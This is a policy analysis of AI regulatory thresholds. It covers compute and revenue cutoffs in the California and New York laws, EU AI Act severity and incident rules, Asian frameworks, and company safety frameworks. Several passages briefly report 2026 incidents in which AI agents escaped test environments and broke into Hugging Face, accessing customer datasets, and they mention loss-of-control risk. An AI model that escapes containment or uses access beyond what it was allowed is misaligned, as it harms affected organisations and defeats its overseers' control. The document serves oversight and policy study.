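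**Computing at the time of use.** A model can often solve a harder problem if its user lets it reason for longer or make many attempts. Generating ten million tokens with a dense 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, roughly a five-millionth of the number used to train Llama. None of this counts as training, even if the extra attempts let the model complete a cyberattack that would otherwise have failed. The Commission acknowledges that a model below its threshold may pose systemic risk because of its reach or its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

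Raman and colleagues warn that small tools built for one field may do significant harm, especially when combined with general models. The Biden order tried to cover such tools in biology, but SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so it would exclude a model that can only design proteins, regardless of how much compute its developer used. The EU's systemic-risk tier would probably exclude it for the same reason.

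These are good reasons not to use compute as the only test, but they do not provide a better test that a regulator could apply before training. They also matter more in California, which lacks the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

Experts have not settled on a replacement either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts between August and October 2024, and wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how governments should set them. By the time the survey ended, the EU had already adopted a compute threshold of 10^25, and California's legislature had passed a bill using 10^26.

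### How many models have passed each threshold

Wiener estimated that no model had passed 10^26 by March 2024. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside analysts who estimated that a few models had, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and they expected other major laboratories to follow soon. If these estimates are right, the compute used to train the largest models grew at least tenfold in 19 months, or more than fourfold a year.

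The Chamber of Commerce was therefore too pessimistic about 10^26, which still covered only a few models a year and a half after its prediction. Its warning fits the European threshold better. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

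The Commission said it chose 10^25 to single out the most advanced models, but the tier now includes tens of models and no longer does that. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would serve that purpose better and match the American laws. It would also end the automatic presumption for models like Llama 3.1 405B, so the Commission would have to designate any that it still considered dangerous.

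## Training-cost and revenue cutoffs, and how the numbers are updated

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford training runs above any fixed compute threshold. To exempt most of these companies, legislators in California and New York added cutoffs based at first on the cost of the training run and later on the developer's revenue.

### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if its developer expected it to perform about as well as a model of that size. At a public event later that year, Senator Wiener announced that a covered model would have to pass 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. He wanted the bill to be "light touch" and to leave out startups and people making smaller models, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.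 Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, told the same audience that it targeted a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Replacing "or" with "and" meant that the bill would not cover later models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however well they performed. The final wording would have missed DeepSeek's models, which were still below that threshold in October 2025.

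The cost test would also have removed models from the bill's coverage as chip prices fell. Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed, need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. That run reaches the $100 million cutoff if a chip rents for $1.78 an hour. The bill would have covered the model at $3 an hour, when the run costs about $168 million, but not at $1, when it costs $56 million. Below $1.78, the 10^26 threshold would have had no effect, because any model that met the cost test would already have used more than 10^26 operations.

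The bill had a separate test for companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the late version described in *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a company became the developer of a new covered model if it spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that spent less had no duties under the bill. This addressed a concern among open-source developers. Wiener had promised them that they would not be liable for a model after someone else had significantly fine-tuned it.

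At $1.78 per chip-hour, fine-tuning with the threshold amount of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. The $10 million test would therefore not have excluded any developer who reached the compute threshold until the rental price fell below about 59 cents per chip-hour.

### Newsom's objection to size

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks (*SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse.

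He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. On this view, a small model that helps run an electrical grid may deserve more attention than a large one that answers customer-service questions.

Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* collects several replies. One critic, Michael Cohen, suggested starting with rules for bigger models and expanding them later. The journalist Kelsey Piper defended separate rules for the most expensive models, partly because they make it easier for startups to enter the market. Mowshowitz argued that regulating uses would not prevent catastrophes, because people with access to a sufficiently capable general model can use it for almost any purpose.

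All three also doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. He had previously warned that the bill would have a chilling effect on small developers, and Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. They may be right, but Newsom's sincerity doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

Newsom was correct that a size threshold misses some dangerous models, but that is a reason to add rules for smaller models and only a weak reason to leave the largest ones without any. Wiener made this point after the veto, writing that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, as Legal Dive reported. The false sense of security Newsom warned about would count against the bill only if it led people to neglect other dangers, and he offered no evidence that it would.

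A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. His objection about small models applies to that law at least as strongly. He may have accepted it because its duties are much lighter, so a badly placed threshold does less harm to the companies it covers.

### SB 53: from no revenue test to $500 million

The bill's text of 8 July 2025 had no training-cost or revenue cutoff. It defined a large developer as anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and all of the bill's duties applied to them.

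A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that a company must also have annual revenue above $100 million to count as a large developer. The committee said this would avoid undue burdens on smaller startups. The figure matched the one in Anthropic's transparency proposal, but the committee did not explain why it set the cutoff at $100 million.

The committee presented the change as a response to Newsom's expert working group, which had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The group thought compute might work best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. Adding a revenue test does little to fix this problem. Because a developer had to meet both tests, the revenue test could only narrow the bill's coverage, so any dangerous developer that the compute test missed would still be exempt.

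By September the figure was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not explain the choice of $500 million. The same round of amendments created a lower tier of duties for developers that meet only the compute test. The duties a company would have therefore depended on the version of the bill, as these three invented developers show. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

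| Annual revenue | Text of 8 July | With the 16 July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties as a developer | Basic report and incident reporting |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic report and incident reporting |
| $700 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The higher threshold helped the company with $300 million in revenue. In return, the bill's supporters got the new tier, which brought the company with $50 million back under the law.

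Another September change may matter more for the biggest companies. The July version of the bill would have required large developers to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model, including small ones. The enacted law requires reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI can therefore release a smaller model without a report, even though its revenue is far above the cutoff.

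In its background on the technology, the committee named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as modern frontier models. But by outside estimates, DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, was still below the 10^26 compute threshold that October, so SB 53 did not cover it, regardless of its revenue.

A revenue test is easy to check, but it measures sales rather than the ability to build a powerful model. Suppose a startup raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and has $20 million in revenue in its first year. California would not require it to write a safety framework and could not fine it under the Act. If its revenue rose to $2 billion in the second year, the heavier duties would not begin until the third, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

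The law counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are under its control or share an owner with it. Google could not avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. An investor's revenue does not count if its stake gives it no control, so a startup could raise billions from a large technology company and still fall below the revenue cutoff.

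Counting spending would close much of this gap. The startup would qualify under the spending test in Anthropic's June 2026 framework if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research in a year. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, but its separate $50 million revenue test would still exclude the startup in its first year.

### New York: from compute spending to revenue

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). An ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million, so training one was normally enough. The total mattered more for a company that made only distilled models, which could count as frontier models at just over $5 million each. At $10 million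 each, the company would have needed to train more than ten to exceed the total.

The March 2026 amendment replaced this training-cost test with California's revenue test. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the result as a narrower group of large developers. The startup with $5 billion from investors, for example, would have had all the duties in New York's first text once it had spent more than $100 million on training, but it has only the basic ones under the amended law.

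*New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This explains why New York chose the same $500 million figure as California, but not why either state should use it.

Loring's January 2026 article also shows that the revenue figure was announced as part of the deal before other changes were known. Loring still expected the law to keep the casualty figure of 100 and the clause on distilled models, but New York State Senate bill S. 8828 dropped both. As a result, a rich company no longer becomes a frontier developer by distilling a powerful model with less than 10^26 operations of its own.

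High revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer in New York either. DWT explains that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could run its whole business on OpenAI's models without being covered. New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, an exemption that California's law lacks.

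New York requires large frontier developers, those that meet its revenue test, to share the operating costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services and file a disclosure statement at least every two years. Failing to file can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The state can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

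### Who can change the numbers

A legislature can always amend its own law. The texts differ in whether anyone else can move a number first.

| Text | Coverage triggers | Severity cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency could change the compute figures; dollar figures rose with inflation | The $500 million figure rose with inflation |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" from 2027 | Only the legislature could change it |
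| SB 53 as enacted | Only the legislature can change them, with yearly advice | Only the legislature can change it, and the yearly advice does not cover it |
| Amended RAISE Act | Only the legislature can change them, with yearly advice from 2028 | Only the legislature can change it, but the yearly advice may cover it |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can amend the compute figure or designate individual models | The definition of systemic risk has no casualty or money figure |

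SB 1047 would have given an agency the most active role in updating the numbers. It would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year afterwards, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The agency could have changed only the compute figures. Even if it had lowered 10^26 to 10^25, a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would still have been exempt, so the agency could not have extended the law to startups with small training budgets.

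The July 2025 text of SB 53 gave a similar job to the Attorney General, who could have used measures of capability or money as well as compute. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he could only have sent the legislature a report with a proposal, and adding those developers would have required a new law. Even this flexible version of SB 53 therefore could not have dealt quickly with the small, dangerous models that Newsom had described.

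Legislators removed the Attorney General's power in the same September amendments that raised the revenue figure. The Department of Technology now recommends changes instead, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature must adopt them before they take effect.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to keep "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" applied to well-resourced companies, and to match any definitions in federal law to the extent that doing so is consistent with the Act's purposes. Keeping the threshold at the frontier can conflict with covering dangerous models. If the leading models reach 10^28 operations, a threshold of 10^26 will no longer identify the frontier, and the department would have a good reason to recommend a higher one, even though a model trained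 with 10^26 operations would be just as dangerous as before.

Commentators disagree about whether the threshold is more likely to cover too many models or too few. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of "scope creep" as more models cross the threshold, while Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* focuses more on the risk that powerful models will stay below it. The foundation says the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, if a recommendation took a year to become law, developers would by then need only about 60 percent as much compute for the same ability (2^(−12/16) ≈ 0.59).

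Both problems can happen at once, so raising or lowering 10^26 would fix one and worsen the other. The legislature partly anticipated this. According to the September committee analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capability as well as new figures for compute or revenue.

The California Department of Technology has started its first review. Its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comment on the three definitions before 1 June 2026. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed, so California had no official recommendation for a different number.

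New York's review will start a year later, in January 2028, but can cover more of the law. The new office must report every year and may recommend updates to any part of the law, including the cutoff of 50 people and $1 billion. It can also make regulations to implement the law and add reporting requirements, but these powers probably do not let it replace a number the legislature wrote into a definition.

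Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a single model without changing the threshold, under Annex XIII, whose criteria include dataset size, training cost, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses.

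This power would let the Commission respond to a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute without waiting for legislators. But a developer below 10^25 cannot be sure before training that it will stay outside the stricter tier. The power also has no effect until the Commission uses it, and as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

Neither American state adjusts the dollar figures in its severity cutoffs for inflation, so the property test will gradually become stricter without a vote. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion of damage in 2035 would be worth about $744 million in 2025 money. The casualty test stays at more than 50 people.

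## How European and Asian rules define serious harm

The definitions of severe harm in the European Union's AI Act contain no sum of money or number of victims, so inflation can't lower the Act's severity cutoff. Other EU laws and Chinese rules on accidents do use numeric thresholds, which are far below California's 50 people and $1 billion.

### Systemic risk and serious incidents

The Act uses "systemic risk" for harm that might happen and "serious incident" for harm that has happened. Developers of highly capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies must report serious incidents.

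The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk must also meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", the abilities that the Act presumes in any model above its 10^25 compute trigger.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
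- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The definition uses the word "significant" where California's uses two figures. This lets it cover harms that California's leaves out, such as a model manipulating voters in a national election without injuring anyone or damaging property.

The first condition makes the European definition narrower in another way. Suppose a terrorist group uses an advanced model to plan an attack that kills 60 people, but a much older model would have given the same help. The risk is probably not systemic, regardless of the death toll, because it is not specific to the most advanced models. California's law could still count the attack, because its exclusion for publicly available information does not apply when the other source is also a foundation model.

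A serious incident needs far less harm. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough for a serious incident, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. If a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously injures ten people a month, the first injury can count as a serious incident, whereas California would probably never add the injuries together.

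A low cutoff is easier to defend when crossing it leads only to a report. The Act's rules for models also don't specify how strong an indirect link must be, which could matter a great deal if a user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in November 2024, asked when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident. It also asked whether a definition written for AI systems, meaning finished applications, suited the models inside them.

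### How a developer sets its own risk tiers

The final Code, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. Its chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, describes how developers should decide whether a risk is acceptable but leaves the decision to them.

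A developer first identifies the systemic risks from its model. The developer must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.

The developer then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in its own safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer can add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk itself. It must allow a safety margin for uncertainties such as abilities its tests may have missed. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

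Suppose a company sets three tiers for biological weapons. A model in the lowest tier repeats textbook material, one in the middle tier can guide a novice through making a known virus, and one in the highest tier can help an expert design a new one. The company might accept a middle-tier model only with strict filters on its answers. It can set these tiers and choose filters without estimating how many people an attack would kill. Another company could use the same tiers and decide that weaker filters are enough.

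The chapter allows developers to measure severity in money. One of its sample formats for a risk estimate is "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage", where the letters are placeholders for numbers. But a developer can instead call a risk "moderate" or "critical", so two companies' estimates may be impossible to compare.

The Code lets a developer update its framework, including its tiers, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and gives the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release. This is only partly true, because a company could still loosen a tier a month before a launch, though the AI Office would see the change and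 could object.

The chapter requires developers to protect their models against non-government attackers, whom it defines as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This gives security teams a specific threat to design against, but the chapter has no comparable figure for how much harm is too much.

The experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. An office can read 15 custom-made frameworks closely, but the lack of a common scale will become a bigger problem if the rules eventually apply to many more developers.

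### Numbers that the drafters dropped

The November 2024 draft asked developers to sort dangerous abilities into "tiers of severity", including one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. It gave no figures, and asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. It also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act treats severity as only one of the two components of risk.

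A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came closer to a common measure. It allowed developers to define their risk tiers by expected harm, among other things. Where possible, they were to use "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable.

The final chapter drops the common scale and allows risk estimates only as a supplement to tiers based on capability. A likely reason is that a common scale would have required someone to set one unacceptable level of risk for the whole industry, and respondents to the first draft may not have agreed on one. This is an inference from the sequence of drafts.

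The second draft also proposed numeric targets called key performance indicators. Developers would have had to set an unacceptable tier for 100 percent of the risks they identified. In a model's safety report, 80 percent of the tests for the highest risk tier would have had to be state of the art, and half of them reproduced through independent or repeat work. These targets measured the quality of the testing and paperwork, so a company that set its tiers badly could have met all of them and still released a model likely to kill thousands of people.

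The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the targets after about three months and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. It stated that the targets should not be expected to return in the final version.

### Deadlines that depend on the type of harm

The Code does use numbers in its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer's deadline runs from when it learns that its model was involved.

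| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer gets five times as long to report a death as to report a damaged power grid, perhaps because the deadlines are meant to limit further harm. A grid failure or a break-in may still be spreading when the report arrives, so reporting it a few days sooner could make a large difference. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger has the same rationale.

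After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the chapter, harm to health can be mental as well as physical, a point California left open.

The five-day rule seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody had to report to California. But the chapter also says that the Act's definitions prevail over the chapter's wording, and the Act's list of serious harms does not mention cyberattacks. A developer could argue that a break-in counts only if it leads to a harm on that list. For Hugging Face, the answer might depend on whether the five customer datasets that the agents accessed contained personal data. If they did, the access may have breached data-protection duties, which exist to protect a fundamental right.

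The reporting deadlines do not cover near misses. The Code's first draft would have required developers to report them to the AI Office. The final text defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not" happen, and developers have to include data on near misses only when they report a related incident. If a model escaped its test environment, reached a hospital's network and then stopped, that would probably be a near miss, so the Code would not require a report, although the escape could lead the company to reassess its own framework.

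The Commission has drafted separate guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates most strictly. Under the draft, companies judge harm to property by how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists considerations for environmental harm, including how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether nature can recover. These criteria give weight to lasting damage even when the financial loss is small, so the destruction of a village's only archive could be more serious than the destruction of a warehouse of replaceable laptops.

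### NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws on technical failures do set sums of money. NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. A 2024 Commission regulation applies it to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and similar companies. Under this regulation, an incident is "significant" if it causes, or could cause, the company a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €4 million, the limit is €200,000. A single death or considerable damage to one person's health also makes an incident significant.

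The Commission first proposed €100,000 and raised the figure to €500,000 after a consultation. That is still less than a thousandth of California's $1 billion. According to the directive's recitals, an early warning can stop an incident from spreading and lets the company ask for help, while a fuller report later provides lessons. This is a good reason for a low threshold, but €300,000 would serve the same purpose.

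NIS2 also handles repeated harm better than California's single-incident rule. If a company has at least two incidents with the same apparent cause within six months, it must add the losses together. If a cloud provider lost €200,000 in each of three break-ins through the same flaw during that period, they would count as one significant incident of €600,000.

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies. It combines several measures, so that no single number decides most cases. An incident that affects critical services is "major" if it passes at least two thresholds. These include:

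- costs and losses above €100,000
- more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10 percent of those using the service
- an incident lasting more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical service

Suppose a software failure locks 120,000 of a bank's two million customers out of its payment service for an hour and costs the bank €150,000. The bank must report it. If the failure affected only 500 customers, the cost alone would not require a report. Some malicious intrusions count as major without meeting a second threshold.

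DORA's rules also list the costs a bank must count, including staff time, lost revenue, compensation to customers, and the fees of lawyers and investigators. In California, lawyers may have to argue over whether such losses count as "property".

Comparing these figures directly with California's would still be misleading, because NIS2 and DORA measure the reporting company's losses. If an AI agent breaks into a cloud provider, the provider reports its own losses under NIS2, and the agent's developer may have no obligations under that law. The draft guidance on AI incidents is meant to avoid double reporting. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, companies with high-risk AI systems in sectors such as critical infrastructure would report most incidents under their own sector's rules and only violations of fundamental rights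 under the AI Act.

### China's grades and South Korea's AI Basic Act

China sorts accidents into four grades by the amount of harm. The State Council's 2007 regulations grade workplace accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct economic loss. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, use a separate scale that includes economic loss and leaked personal data. An incident falls into a grade if it meets any one of that grade's thresholds.

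| Grade | Workplace: deaths | Workplace: serious injuries | Workplace: loss in yuan | Cybersecurity: loss in yuan | Cybersecurity: people whose data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | 100 million | 100 million |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 to 100 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Relatively major | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 to 50 million | 5 million | 1 million |
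| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | Lower | Lower |

China's highest grade begins at losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million), roughly a seventieth of California's property threshold. The casualty figures are closer. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would meet California's threshold and fall in China's second-highest grade. An accident that killed 30 people and injured no one else would fall in China's highest grade but not meet California's threshold, because China sets separate figures for deaths and injuries, while California adds them together.

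Grades also avoid the sharp jump that a single cutoff creates. A factory accident with 29 deaths is still investigated, but by a slightly less senior body than one with 30.

Neither set of rules was written for AI models, and both apply only partly to AI services. The workplace regulations could apply if a faulty robot kills three factory workers, but probably not if a chatbot gives three members of the public fatal advice. The cybersecurity measures apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one, including companies that offer AI models online. Most operators must report an incident of the third grade or above within four hours. The incident must harm a network, an information system or its data, so an attack that steals a million users' chat records would count, but a model helping somebody make a poison would not.

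South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates AI directly and defines serious harm without specifying a number of victims or an amount of damage. It classifies a system as "high-impact" if the system may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. The Act's main numeric threshold, set by government decree, is 10^26 operations, the same as the American figure. Developers of models that reach this threshold and meet the decree's other criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and prepare for safety incidents. The Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large developer has little financial reason to dispute whether a harm is "significant".

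### Asking questions before mass harm occurs

The summer's break-ins were the first real test of whether a definition without numbers lets a regulator act sooner. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies. By 1 September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

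OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

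The Commission could ask its questions without first finding 51 casualties or estimating the damage. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model and demand access to the source code. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

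A panel of 60 independent experts can also start this process by alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

In early December, nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, or up to €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

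The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models, and the reference to development would have little effect if development were entirely exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether a test meant to stay in a sealed environment becomes a real-world test when the model escapes.

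The Commission's case would be stronger if the tested models were versions of ones the companies already sold in Europe. If it loses on this point, the EU will have the same gap as California for incidents inside a laboratory, though because of a research exemption rather than a casualty threshold.

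## Severity numbers in company safety frameworks

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both leave large developers to write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had already set its own severity cutoff in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where a footnote defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even the lowest amounts that fit this definition, 2,000 people and $200 billion, are 40 times California's casualty threshold and 200 times its damage threshold.

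### OpenAI's choice of thousands of people

OpenAI says it sets a high bar because the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Like the California committee's remark about "the most dire situations", this reasoning would justify a threshold of hundreds or tens of thousands of deaths as well as it justifies one of thousands.

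OpenAI uses the definition in deciding which capabilities to track. A capability becomes a "tracked category" only if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible route from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must reach the scale in the footnote, be impossible to cause with older tools, such as those of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

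OpenAI's first version also covered persuasion. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the company dropped it in 2025, saying the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and pointed to the first version's top threshold, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. Such a model could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths, for example by turning people against a vaccine during an epidemic. But those deaths would build up over months, and other people could try to counter the message, so persuasion might fail the test for immediate or irreparable harm even if it caused enough deaths to qualify as severe.

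### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used similar figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. In the summaries that open *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and the 2025 version, Anthropic describes the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but gives no figure for that harm.

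By April 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reproduces the wording. A model reaches the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The upper threshold concerns help for expert teams, and damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so an attack with 51 victims is far below the upper threshold.

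Anthropic has had trouble applying this language. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It added that the upper threshold, read literally, might cover many existing models, because they already give "significant help" to people working on new weapons. Anthropic said this reading missed the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Specifying a number of deaths would not have solved the problem, because the question was how much help counts as significant.

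Google DeepMind refers directly to the size of the harm but gives no number. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses the same phrase. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind researchers wrote elsewhere that society should decide whether a harm is severe.

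DeepMind needs a severity number more than OpenAI does, because its threshold for hacking depends on the amount of damage. OpenAI's describes what a model can do, so a tester can check it without first deciding how much damage is severe. It is reasonable that a company should not decide alone how many deaths are severe, but California's legislature has since supplied an answer of sorts. DeepMind could adopt that answer or explain why it prefers another.

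### From a severity number to a capability threshold

A company tests a model before release, when there is no damage to count, so it has to translate its severity number into a capability threshold.

For example, OpenAI bases its capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons on a severity number. It starts with harm on the scale of thousands of casualties, then writes a threat model, which is an account of how somebody could use AI to cause that harm. In one threat model, terrorists without much training attack with a known pathogen or chemical. OpenAI then asks what an AI model would have to do to make this meaningfully more likely. It sets the "High" threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021.

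Testers look for signs of that ability, for example by checking whether the model can solve problems in laboratory procedures. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out all the laboratory work without human help. OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create such a threat could cause millions of deaths. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

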